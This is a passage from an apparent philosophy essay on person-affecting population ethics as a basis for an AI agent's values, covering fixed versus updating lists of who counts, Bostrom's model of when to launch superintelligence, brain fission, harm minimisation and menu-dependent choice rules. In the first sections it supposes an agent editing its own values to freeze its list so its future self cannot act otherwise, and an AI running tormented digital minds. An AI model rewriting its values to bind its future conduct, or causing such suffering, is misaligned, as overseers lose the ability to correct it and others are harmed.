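A list could also include some future people. Actualism counts everyone who will ever actually exist, a restriction that Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, attributes to the philosopher W. V. Quine. But its verdicts depend on what the agent chooses, whereas a fixed list stays the same whatever the agent does.

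Presentism is a more natural alternative that adds people to the list as they are born. At any given time, a presentist agent has a well-defined utility function, but that function changes with each birth, and the earlier and later functions can conflict.

Suppose that next year the agent will have 10 units of a resource to hand out. Each unit can give the people alive today 1 unit of welfare, or it can give Alice, who will be a newborn by then, 3 units. Next year Alice will be on the list, so the agent will compare 10 with 30 and give her everything. Today she is not on the list, so the agent compares 10 with 0 and wants the people alive today to have everything. If it foresees what it will do next year, it will sacrifice up to 10 units of their welfare to prevent that choice. If prevention takes 4 units, they end up with 6 instead of 0, and Alice gets 0 instead of 30.

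The most the agent would give up doesn't depend on how much Alice stands to gain. If each unit of the resource gave her 3,000 units of welfare, the limit would still be 10, because the people on today's list can't lose more than that.

An agent that can edit its own values can prevent the transfer by deleting the rule that adds newborns to its list. Adopting the total view wouldn't prevent it, since a total utilitarian would also give the resources to Alice. It might even make things worse by the agent's current standards, because a total utilitarian would create Alice if doing so took 5 units from existing people and gave her a life worth 20. The agent therefore has reason to freeze its list rather than adopt the total view.

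Freezing the list of people who count also answers Millwood's complaint about presentists who sabotage their own later choices. An agent with a frozen list has no need to do this, because its later self will have the same goals.

A fixed list gives consistency only to an agent that doesn't care today how Alice's life would go. Someone might object that this misdescribes presentists. A woman planning to have a child expects to love the child and doesn't want to prevent that love, and perhaps a presentist can likewise endorse today the wider concern it will have next year. But then it already wants Alice to do well if she comes to exist, so it already prefers World 3 to World 2. If it also regards each of them as exactly as good as World 1, its judgments contradict each other again.

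Fixing the list makes the date on which it is fixed extremely important. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, discusses Broome's example of a premature baby whom we can save only by lowering her sibling's standard of living. Broome compares this with a case in which the baby doesn't exist yet but soon will. The cases differ only in the very short time that the baby has already lived, yet many people think this difference is decisive.

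Kowalczyk suggests that such extreme sensitivity to a tiny difference may be a fault in a moral view, but grants that the general principle against it needs a better defence. Any view that favours existing people has such a boundary, but with an updating list, a child crosses it at birth. With a frozen list, a child born a minute before the freeze counts in full for the rest of her life, while one born a minute after it never counts. The agent would have had the same reason to freeze its list a day or a year earlier, so who is on it depends on when the agent first became able to edit itself.

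### People born too late

Once the list closes, the happiness and suffering of later people matter only through their effects on people on the list. Thornley imagines that Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If new people's welfare doesn't count, Nikita acts wrongly, which is very hard to believe. An AI with such a list would have no objection to running a billion tormented digital minds, and if they did slightly useful work for people on the list, it would have a reason to run them. After the last listed person died, nothing could change the AI's total, so it would have no preference about what happened next.

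A second term can deal with the suffering. Let the agent add up the welfare of everyone on the list as before, and then subtract for anyone off the list whose welfare is below zero:

V(x) = Σ w_i(x) for everyone on L + Σ min(w_j(x), 0) for everyone else.

The expression min(w, 0) equals w if w is negative and 0 otherwise. V still gives each outcome a single number that doesn't depend on the other options, so the agent remains an expected-utility maximizer. The agent now sides with Nikita and has a consistent version of the Asymmetry.

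But Worlds 2 and 3 still tie, because min(20, 0) and min(80, 0) are both 0. The agent would sacrifice up to 20 units of listed people's welfare to raise Alice's welfare from −20 to 0, but nothing to raise it further. If it were designing digital workers, it would make their lives just good enough not to be bad.

V also doesn't let good new lives make up for bad ones, a problem that Beckstead raised for strict asymmetric views. In one of Thornley's examples, we can add Vivianne, who would have a good life, and Mana, whose life would be slightly bad, at −1. Adding both lowers V by 1, however good Vivianne's life would be. The agent also won't accept even the smallest harm to listed people for the sake of good new lives. In a case that Thornley relays, it would let humanity end with the present generation to spare one person the small pain of a scratched finger.

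No additional term can make World 3 better than World 2 while keeping the agent neutral about Alice's existence, because that would bring back the original contradiction. An agent that wants to rank the two worlds differently must stop being neutral about one of them or stop using a single number for each outcome.

### Superintelligence for the people alive today

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom works out what an agent that counts only people alive today would want. He argues that launching superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

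The 97% threshold described earlier is based on the assumption that people would live for about 1,400 years after a successful launch. Bostrom gets that figure from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for about 1/0.0007 years, or just over 1,400. Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because superintelligence might also reduce deaths from accidents and disease, and might let people upload their minds and keep backups.

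The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 1 − 40/120, or about 67%.

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

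t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is still about 32%. Another year of safety work would then reduce the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and so of losing a 68% chance at a vastly longer life. These two effects nearly cancel, and after that waiting does more harm than good. If the risk had started at 20%, it would be best under the model to launch at once.

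Someone who also counted future generations would see little reason to stop at 32%. Bostrom's earlier work (2003) showed that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

Other versions of the model change the timing but not the general picture. Caring less about distant years usually favours waiting longer, but can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better. If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the agent becomes more cautious. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a working system to study. In many versions, the best plan is therefore what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching that stage quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

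The people on the list would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so their interests generally favour an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to bring the date forward. A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would favour a later date. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%.

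The paper adds large caveats. It leaves the impersonal perspective for later work and sets aside digital minds with moral status. It lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, such as by pushing development into secret military programmes, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think the caveats are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which an author defends a modest claim when challenged while readers take away a much bolder one. Here the modest claim is that certain conclusions follow from a person-affecting stance, and the bolder one is that the world should hurry. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. That is a reasonable complaint about the paper's likely influence, but it doesn't show that the calculation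 is wrong.

The lack of any discussion of consent also troubles Haggstrom, who would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. Adding up welfare does not produce that requirement, and neither does the total view.

Haggstrom's more important objection is that most of the paper measures how long and how well people live, whereas many people, including Haggstrom, also care about future generations. Bostrom mentions such preferences in a footnote but doesn't include them in the models. An agent with a fixed list could include them by counting how far an outcome satisfies the listed people's preferences, and it would still have an ordinary utility function.

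Suppose that each person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as *h* extra years of life, and that humanity survives for certain if nobody launches superintelligence. A launch is worthwhile when (1 − x)(1,400 + *h*) is greater than 40 + *h*, where x is the risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk falls from about 97% when *h* is 0 to about 57% when *h* is 1,000 and about 12% when *h* is 10,000. Future people would still not be on the list, but the agent could have strong reasons to protect them because the people on the list value humanity's survival.

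Another objection builds on Bostrom's remark that the risk can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet by the model's measure, this certain loss is exactly as good as a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it better, because the survivors could have descendants.

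The comparison is open to objection. In the gamble everyone shares the same fate, which matters to people who dislike unequal outcomes, and choosing whom to kill may be worse than running a risk that falls on everybody. But a sum over a fixed list includes neither consideration. An agent that treated this sum as the whole of ethics would accept both deals, because both raise life expectancy.

Bostrom's paper also shows how a frozen list differs from an updating one. In the simple model, both lists give the same launch date, because it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level, regardless of who is alive. In practice, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom warns that a new cohort might have replaced them by then and have its own reasons for delay, so that the launch would never happen. An agent with a frozen list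 would not wait for the new cohort's sake, and it would become more impatient as the people on the list grew old.

### When one person becomes two

A list of names is useful only if the agent can later tell who counts as a listed person. This is usually easy for human beings, but it becomes much harder if people can upload their minds, and harder still if one upload can run as a thousand copies. The post *person moment affecting views* connects person-affecting views with the "further-fact" view of identity. On that view, someone could know every physical fact about Alice and her brain upload and still not know whether they are the same person.

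Thornley's fission problem makes this difficulty precise. Anna can live an undivided life with a welfare of 80. Alternatively, surgeons can split her brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. Each of the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would have all of Anna's psychological features, and her stream of consciousness would continue without interruption into both. Thornley considers three versions of the split:

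- Split A: Anna has 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each after it.
- Split B: Anna has 10, Lefty has 90 and Righty has 10.
- Split C: Anna has 10, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each.

If only Anna's name is on the list, the totals depend on how much of Lefty's and Righty's welfare the agent counts.

| Share of Lefty's and Righty's welfare that counts | No split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
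|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 80 | 170 | 60 | 70 |
| All | 80 | 270 | 110 | 130 |

Counting none of it means refusing Split A, supposedly for Anna's sake. But if the surgeons destroyed the right half of her brain and only Lefty woke up, Anna would have everything that matters in survival and a wonderful life ahead of her. It is hard to see how Righty surviving too could make this worse for her. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. Counting only Lefty, or only Righty, would be arbitrary, because the two can be alike in every relevant way.

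Counting half of each seems a fair compromise, and it suits someone who thinks that Anna is identical to one of the two but that there is no fact about which. It gives a sensible answer for Split A, but it implies that Split C is worse than no split. Thornley argues that this can't be right. With Lefty alone, Split B would give Anna 10 followed by 90, which is better than 80, and adding Righty's good life doesn't make it worse for her. Split C is better still, because Righty gains much more than Lefty loses. Split C is therefore better than no split for Anna, who is the only person on the agent's list, so the agent fails her if it refuses.

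Taking the average of the branches does no better. Suppose that Lefty alone will exist, with a welfare of −100. Anna can arrange for Righty to exist too, with a welfare of −10, but this will lower Lefty's welfare to −180. The average rises from −100 to −95, but the change seems plainly worse for Anna.

The remaining option is to count both in full, which brings back many of the total view's problems. If a listed person has a wonderful life worth 100, splitting her at once into a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, raises the total to 1,000. The agent should therefore split everyone on the list into enormous numbers of people with drab lives, which Thornley calls Repugnant Fission. Thornley also describes a world in which people reproduce by splitting, like amoebae. There the agent should sacrifice nearly everything good in the lives of the present generation for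 less than a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future, as the total view requires in the ordinary case.

The best reply is that these results are less troubling than the originals, because the people who benefit are the ones who make the sacrifices. Splitting Anna gives her more good life, whereas creating a stranger benefits no one who already exists. If Anna accepts a drab life now for a small chance of countless wonderful branches, she is at least taking the risk for her own sake.

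Thornley's answer to this reply depends on the case. Counting branches in full can require us to create a happy new branch of one person instead of relieving someone else's suffering, and the benefit to the first person doesn't compensate the second. In Repugnant Fission, every drab life belongs to someone continuous with a person who could have had a wonderful life, which arguably makes the outcome worse than if the drab lives belonged to strangers. On the sacrifice in the amoeba world, Thornley admits to having no further arguments and simply reports that the appeal to self-interest doesn't help much.

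The reply seems stronger than that in the last case. Most people think it matters whether we take a desperate gamble for ourselves or have to take it for strangers. Thornley's answer about relieving somebody else's suffering is harder to rebut, because in a sum over the list, one listed person's extra branches can always outweigh another's pain.

The fixed-list view is still consistent, since each row of the table comes from an ordinary utility function. But if people were easy to copy, an AI that counted every copy in full would have the same reason as a total utilitarian to fill its computers with minds whose lives are worth living. The main difference is that all of them would have to be continuations of people on the list, even when some new kind of mind would be happier or need fewer resources to run.

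Kowalczyk argues that cases of fission and of extremely long lives support a more radical conclusion, that personal identity has no moral importance of its own. If so, an agent has no good reason to keep a list of persons. Kowalczyk adds that this would not establish the total view. Someone who denies that personal identity matters in itself could still care about the average welfare of momentary stages of lives, or about how equally welfare is spread among those stages.

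## The case for rules that depend on the available options

An agent with a fixed list satisfies every condition of expected-utility theory, but it no longer cares whether Alice is slightly happy or very happy. An agent can keep caring about how happy she is, and stay neutral about her existence, by letting its verdict on World 2 depend on whether World 3 is available. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Defenders of such rules answer that the alternatives are relevant, because whether someone can complain about an outcome depends on what else we could have done.

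### What Alice could complain about

In one of Parfit's cases, a couple can have no child or have a child with a mild disability, whose life would be well worth living. Either choice seems permissible. But if the couple could also have the same child without the disability, having her with it seems wrong, although having no child is still fine. Her life with the disability would be the same as before, but her parents could no longer defend their choice to her by saying that the only alternative was no life at all. Similarly, Alice can complain in World 2 about having 20 instead of 80 only if World 3 was available.

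Meacham's version of harm minimisation measures such complaints by how far people's welfare falls short of the most they could have had. Choosing World 2 therefore does 60 units of harm when World 3 is available and none when it isn't. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm. When calculating the most welfare a person could have had, Meacham counts outcomes in which she doesn't exist as 0, which yields the Asymmetry. If Alice's only possible life had a welfare of −20, creating her would do 20 units of harm.

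In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Johann Frick (2020) defends this way of thinking about welfare by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Similarly, you have a reason to keep a promise once you have made it, but the fact that you would keep a promise is no reason to make one. On this view, if Alice is going to exist, we have a reason to prefer World 3 to World 2, but her potential happiness gives us no reason to bring her into existence. Frick's dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, presents this view as a principled basis for challenging the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

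Critics doubt that the explanation succeeds. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) find it more plausible than earlier accounts but still object to it. The forum post *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions in contrasting reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern the people in them.

Temkin reaches a more radical conclusion from a similar thought about equality. Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, describes Temkin's view that the same inequality can be better or worse depending on what we compare it with. An unequal population may be unobjectionable if the worse-off people would otherwise not have existed, but unfair if we could have shared resources more equally among the same people. Temkin concludes that "better than" is not transitive, while Weber rejects the comparative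 view of equality and the argument built on it. Meacham concludes from Temkin's cases that no relation of being better all things considered can be at once transitive, independent of the available options, and directly tied to what we ought to do. Temkin gives up transitivity, while Meacham would give up one of the other two properties.

### Which conditions the Alice case breaks

The philosopher Rush Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, studies these rules without assuming that anything is better than anything else. The basic tool is a choice function, which assigns to each menu of options the ones that are permissible. Harm minimisation gives this choice function for Alice:

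| Available worlds | Permissible worlds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Several conditions describe how verdicts on different menus should fit together:

- Property α: if an option is permissible on a menu, it stays permissible when we remove other options.
- Property β: if two options are both permissible on a menu, then on any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is.
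- Path Independence: we can divide a menu into parts, keep only the permissible options from each part and then choose among those, and the result is always the same as if we had considered the whole menu at once.

The Alice case satisfies Property α, since Worlds 1 and 3 each stay permissible on every smaller menu that contains them. It violates Property β, because Worlds 1 and 2 are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding World 3 makes World 2 impermissible while World 1 stays permissible. It satisfies Path Independence, because we end up with Worlds 1 and 3 whichever two worlds we consider first.

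Properties α and β hold together exactly when the permissible options are always those at the top of one complete and transitive ranking. Path Independence is weaker and holds exactly when the permissible options are always those that come top on at least one of a set of such rankings. Two rankings are enough to produce the judgments about Alice. One is the total view's, with World 3 first, then World 2, then World 1. The other puts World 1 first, then World 3, then World 2. Worlds 1 and 3 are therefore permissible when all three are available, and World 2 is permissible only when World 3 is missing. These judgments require only a modest departure from ordinary maximizing.

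### The Mere Addition Paradox

A larger case requires more. Suppose the same ten people exist in all three populations below, and the same 9,990 others exist in A+ and E.

| Population | The ten | The 9,990 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 1 | 10,990 | about 1.1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 20,000 | 2 |

If the only options are A and A+, it seems permissible to choose A+, which differs from A only by adding people whose lives are worth living. Stewart calls this principle Mere Addition. If the only options are A+ and E, it seems we must choose E, where the same people have a higher total wellbeing and are all equally well off. This follows from a principle called Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. If the only options are A and E, most people think we must choose A, since permitting E would mean accepting a weak form of the Repugnant Conclusion.

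These three judgments can't all be true if they are about which population is better and betterness is transitive, which is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. They don't contradict each other if they are about what we may choose from each pair. But Stewart proves that the paradox returns if we also accept Path Independence. Anyone who accepts that condition, Mere Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism has to permit choosing E when the only alternative is A.

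The economist Susumu Cato has given a shorter proof. In it, X > Y means that X is the only permissible choice between X and Y. Path Independence implies that this relation is transitive. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism gives E > A+. If we must also choose A over E, then A > E, and by transitivity A > A+. But Mere Addition permits A+ when A is the alternative, so A > A+ is false. We must therefore permit E when A is the alternative. Cato also shows that weaker conditions than Path Independence suffice. One is that if two options are both permissible on a menu, neither can be the only permissible option on a larger menu.

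In a later paper that Stewart discusses, Frick rejects that pattern of reasoning. He argues that when E is available, A+ is unjust, because we could have given the 9,990 people a fairer share. But the availability of A makes E impermissible, so A is the only permissible choice of the three. Minimising harm also leads to A. With all three available, A does no harm, A+ does 9,990 units (one for each of the people who could have had 2), and E does 980 (98 for each of the original ten).

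The verdict on A+ now depends on the order in which an agent compares the options. If the agent compares A with E first, it discards E and then finds both A and A+ permissible. If it compares A+ with E first, it discards A+ and then chooses A over E. Someone who controls the order can therefore control whether A+ is permissible.

Frick answers that an agent who knows that all three options will come up should judge each of them as if all three were available at once. Such an agent rejects A+ whatever order the options come in. Stewart points out that it must then reject A+ even when A is the only other option available at the time, so foresight overrides Mere Addition. The choices of an agent without foresight still depend on the order.

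Meacham regards this kind of menu dependence as a strength. If at least one option is always permissible, no rule can match the three natural judgments about pairs and also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who find those judgments compelling therefore have a reason to give up independence, whatever they think of harm minimisation.

### Escaping with a single ranking

Cato also describes a theory that avoids the paradox without using different rankings for different menus. Under "Theory α" (unrelated to Property α), population X is strictly better than population Y in either of two situations:

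- X and Y are the same size, and X has a higher total.
- X is smaller and has a higher average, and Y is not simply X with extra people added.

An option is permissible if no available option is strictly better. E is better than A+ because they have the same number of people and E has more total welfare (20,000 rather than 10,990). A is better than E because A is smaller, its average welfare is higher (100 rather than 2), and E isn't an extension of A, since the original ten people lose most of their welfare in E. Neither A nor A+ is better than the other, because A+ is an extension of A. When all three options are available, only A is permissible, and the rule gives the verdict most people wanted for each pair.

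The ranking isn't transitive, since A is better than E and E is better than A+, but A isn't better than A+. It is acyclic, however, meaning that no chain of strict improvements leads back to its starting point. One population can be strictly better than another only if it is no larger, so every population in a cycle would have to be the same size. Theory α ranks populations of the same size by their totals, so each step would have to raise the total, and the chain could never return to its starting point. At least one option is therefore always permissible in a finite set of options.

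In the Alice case, Theory α permits exactly the same worlds as harm minimisation for every set of options, but it does much worse in other cases. Suppose one person has a welfare of 97 and we can add either one person at −1 or three people at 1. Adding the suffering person gives an average welfare of 48, while adding the three gives an average of 25, so the theory requires us to add the suffering person. Cato avoids this result in a variant that compares the worst-off person in each population instead of the averages.

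Both versions allow us to create a person whose life is nothing but suffering, because the resulting population is an extension of the original. If Ben could have 40 alone, or 41 with Alice existing at 20, Theory α requires us to choose the first option, although the second is better for Ben and gives Alice a good life. Theory α proves that the paradox has a consistent solution, but because of these flaws an agent would need a better theory to act on.

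### Borrowing from voting theory

Some person-affecting judgments form a full circle of requirements, which no acyclic ranking can accommodate. Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives this example:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Act 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Harm minimisation requires Act 2 over Act 1 for Adam's sake, Act 3 over Act 2 because Eve and Cain gain more than Adam loses, and Act 1 over Act 3, again for Adam's sake. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle, with one majority preferring X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Voting theorists have methods for choosing a winner in such cases, and Thomas adapts one called beatpath.

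The method uses the strength of the reasons behind each comparison. Suppose we measure strength by the net gain to people who exist in both outcomes. The reason to move from Act 1 to Act 2 then has a strength of 5, the reason to move from Act 2 to Act 3 has a strength of 30 (a gain of 40 minus Adam's loss of 10), and the reason to move from Act 3 to Act 1 has a strength of 5. A chain of moves is as strong as its weakest link. One act beats another if the strongest chain leading to it from the other is stronger than the strongest chain leading back, and an act is permissible if nothing beats it.

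A chain of strength 30 leads from Act 2 to Act 3, but the only chain back goes through Act 1 and has a strength of 5, so Act 3 beats Act 2. The other comparisons tie at 5, so Acts 1 and 3 are permissible. In the Alice case, the move from World 2 to World 3 has a strength of 60 and comparisons with World 1 have a strength of 0, so the method permits Worlds 1 and 3.

Beatpath does better than harm minimisation in a case that Thomas takes from Jacob Ross. Act 1 gives Adam 10 and doesn't create Eve. Act 2 gives Adam and Eve 20 each. Act 3 gives Adam −200 and Eve 100. Harm minimisation requires Act 2 when either of the other acts is the only alternative, but it requires Act 1 when all three are available. Act 1 then harms Adam by 10, while Act 2 harms Eve by 80, because she could have had 100, and Act 3 harms Adam by 220. It is hard to believe that adding the terrible third act could make it wrong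 to give both people 20. Beatpath selects Act 2 because it always selects an option that wins every pairwise comparison.

The beatpath method requires the strengths of all the reasons to be comparable, and Thomas acknowledges that it isn't clear how to apply it when they aren't. The agent also has to decide what those reasons are before it can use the method to work out from its comparisons which options are permissible. For example, it has to decide whether creating happy people can justify making existing people worse off.

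### When a losing option changes the result

Thornley presses a further objection to views that permit either option in a choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100. Posting as EJT, Thornley adds another option, which produces a case called Expanded Non-Identity:

1. Create Amy at 1.
2. Create Bobby at 100.
3. Create both, at 10 each.

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may do so even though creating both would be better for her, give Bobby a good life and make the two equally well off. If creating both is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add Amy's mediocre life, and the same holds if Bobby could have had far more than 100. If creating Bobby alone is the only permissible option, adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley calls this last implication "Losers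 Can Dislodge Winners" and compares it to Morgenbesser switching to blueberry pie on hearing that cherry is also available.

Narrow harm minimisation has this last implication. Creating only Amy, at 1, does her 9 units of harm, because she could have had 10. Creating both does 90 units of harm to Bobby, and creating only Bobby does no harm.

The same feature made A+ depend on the order of comparison. Path Independence is equivalent to Property α together with Aizerman's Axiom. Under Aizerman's Axiom, removing impermissible options never makes another impermissible option permissible. Losers Can Dislodge Winners violates this axiom. The Alice case doesn't violate the axiom, because World 3, which makes World 2 impermissible, is itself permissible.

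In an even stranger example from Meacham, we can create nobody, create two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, or create the same two people with 6 and 9. Either way of creating them harms one of them by 1 unit, so when all three options are available we must create nobody, although both people would have good lives. Meacham replies that this seems wrong only because we are tacitly assuming independence. Each way of creating the two people is permissible when the only alternative is creating nobody, so we expect both to stay permissible. But the verdict is odd even without that assumption, since neither person would want us to avoid a 1-unit complaint by not creating them.

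St. Jules, in a comment on EJT's post, thinks the pie story is misleading. Nobody has given a reason why cherry pie should affect a choice between apple and blueberry, but on a person-affecting view the option of creating both matters because it means Amy could have had 10. St. Jules also compares the new option to private information, since people often change their minds when they learn more about their choices. A planner who foresees the extra option doesn't have to lose anything.

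The comparison with pie seems unfair, because the new option supports a complaint on Amy's behalf. But that complaint explains only why creating Amy at 1 is wrong. Acting on it doesn't help her, because the agent creates Bobby instead.

Another commenter on *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* objected that Amy and Bobby don't exist yet, so they have no identities for the argument to rely on. In reply, Thornley replaced the names with two pairs of gametes. One pair would produce a person with welfare 1, the other would produce a person with welfare 100, and using both would produce two people with welfare 10 each. The same three verdicts are still available, and they have the same problems.

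### Two levers

Wide views, including Meacham's own, require us to create Bobby rather than Amy when we can create exactly one of them. In Expanded Non-Identity, these views can imply that creating just Bobby is the only permissible option. This doesn't require that adding an impermissible option make a permissible one wrong, because creating just Amy was already wrong when the only alternative was creating just Bobby. But wide views have trouble when the choices come one after the other.

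Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy with welfare 1. Pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation, and leaving it up creates him with welfare 100. We decide about the left lever, lock in that decision, and then decide about the right one. Taken separately, each decision is about whether to create one happy person, so a person-affecting view permits either choice. It therefore permits pulling both levers, which creates only Amy.

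Now suppose someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither. The choice is then between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling both. It seems absurd that pulling both levers at once is wrong when pulling them one at a time is permissible, since the result for everyone is the same.

A wide view could instead forbid the whole sequence. But then what we may do now would depend on what we did long ago. If a friend asks whether to have a child, we would need to ask whether they had ever declined a chance to have a happier child. If they had, having a child now would be wrong, even if the child would have a wonderful life.

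Thornley shows that no intermediate wide view avoids both problems. Suppose that what is permissible depends neither on whether the levers are tied together nor on our past choices. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied, so it is also wrong when they aren't. If we have pulled the left lever, we must therefore leave the right one up. Since past choices don't matter, we must also leave it up if we didn't pull the left one. This would require us to create Bobby, which contradicts the person-affecting view.

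St. Jules accepts that the options still open to us can affect what is permissible. Before we pull either lever, a plan that leaves only Amy is wrong, because a plan that leaves only Bobby is available. Once we pull the left lever, Amy will exist whatever we do, so we can no longer create Bobby alone. We may then decline to create him. The mistake was pulling the left lever without committing to create Bobby. St. Jules compares this to the case of a stranded hitchhiker who can get a lift only by credibly promising to pay the driver once they reach town.

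Thornley answers that the hitchhiker benefits from making a binding promise, but a commitment to create Bobby doesn't benefit Amy. If the commitment benefits Bobby, that suggests we ought to create him even when Amy isn't involved. St. Jules replies that the wide view itself gives a reason for the commitment, since on that view a world with only Bobby is better than a world with only Amy.

Olle Risberg suggested another defence, that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley tests this with four buttons, which create just Amy, just Bobby, both or neither. The last two options are available here, so Risberg's explanation would permit us to create just Amy, which goes against the spirit of a wide view. St. Jules's version avoids this by forbidding the Amy button while the Bobby button is available.

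Lukas Gloor thinks that Thornley wants more precision than the ethics of creating people can provide. Gloor proposes a minimal duty not to disregard the interests of possible people when considering them would take little effort. On this view, it is careless to create Amy with a welfare of 1 when we could just as easily have created Bobby with a welfare of 100. But a 20-year-old who wants a child doesn't have to wait 15 years for a technology that would make a happier child possible. This sensibly describes how people think about parenthood, but an AI following it would still need to know how much effort the duty requires.

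St. Jules's reply makes wide views consistent for an agent that plans its choices in advance. It is less satisfying for an agent that makes each choice as it arises, because that agent can permissibly reach an outcome it should never have planned. The difference would matter in practice, since a system that creates many minds could make the same decisions one at a time or in a single batch. The agent could also adopt a rule that takes its past choices into account, but it would then give a different answer to the friend with a happier child in the past.

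### Writing the menu into the outcome

Describing outcomes in more detail can make any of these rules fit a utility function. "World 2 when World 3 was available" and "World 2 when it wasn't" can count as different outcomes, so a harm minimiser can give the first a utility of −60 and the second a utility of 0. Since no outcome then appears on two different menus, the agent can't violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Meacham credits this defence to the philosopher Melinda Roberts but doesn't rely on it, because the independence condition would then rule nothing out.

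Stewart has the same worry. For any choice function, however erratic, we can construct a separate transitive ranking for each menu by placing the permissible options above the others. Equivalently, we can assign a utility of 1 to each permissible choice on its own menu and 0 to everything else. Morgenbesser then maximizes utility by ordering apple pie when cherry is unavailable and blueberry when it is available. So does an agent that chooses World 2 only on menus with an odd number of options. If every pattern of behaviour passes the test, passing it is no evidence that an agent's values make sense.

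Cato responds by restricting how rankings may differ between menus. If X is at least as good as Y on a large menu, X must also be at least as good as Y on every smaller menu that contains both. Rankings of this kind exist exactly when the choice function satisfies Property α. The restriction therefore rules out harm minimisation, which violates Property α in Ross's case because it permits Act 1 on the full menu but not when Act 3 is removed.

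The charge of emptiness applies to the claim that harm minimisation is made rational by a utility function over outcomes paired with the available options. It doesn't apply to harm minimisation as a moral theory, because the theory's formula forbids World 2 whenever World 3 is available, for a reason we can state and criticise.

Gambles cause more trouble. Suppose the agent minimises expected harm, and Eve would have a welfare of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails but −1 if it lands on its edge, which is very unlikely. Creating her carries a tiny expected harm, while not creating her carries none, so the agent must not create her. Almost anyone has some chance of a bad life, so the view would rule out having children in general, and Thomas rejects it partly for that reason.

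Measuring harm by expected welfare, with non-existence counted as 0, pushes the agent towards the total view. Suppose one act gives Adam and Eve 10 each for certain. The alternative gives Adam 15 for certain, but creates Eve, also at 15, only if a coin lands on its edge. Eve's expected welfare under the alternative is close to 0, so it harms her by almost 10. That outweighs Adam's gain of 5, so the agent must choose the first act, which is certain to create Eve.

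### Paying for fewer options

If an agent's utilities don't depend on which options are available, it never gains from losing an option, apart from effects such as temptation or other people's reactions. The best outcome with the extra option is always at least as good as the best without it. This is no longer guaranteed if the utilities depend on the available options.

In the Alice case, a harm minimiser would pay nothing to remove World 3, since it can choose a world with no harm whether or not World 3 is available. In Ross's case, however, removing Act 3 raises the harm minimiser's utility from −10 to 0, even though it would never have chosen that act. With all three acts available, the least harm it can do is 10, by choosing Act 1. Without Act 3, it can choose Act 2 and do no harm.

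Suppose someone offers to remove Act 3 in exchange for lowering Adam's welfare by 5 units. An agent that considers only the options it will have afterwards accepts, and then chooses Act 2, which leaves Adam at 15 and Eve at 20. But it could have ignored Act 3 and chosen Act 2 at the start, which would have left both of them at 20, so it has made Adam worse off without benefiting anyone.

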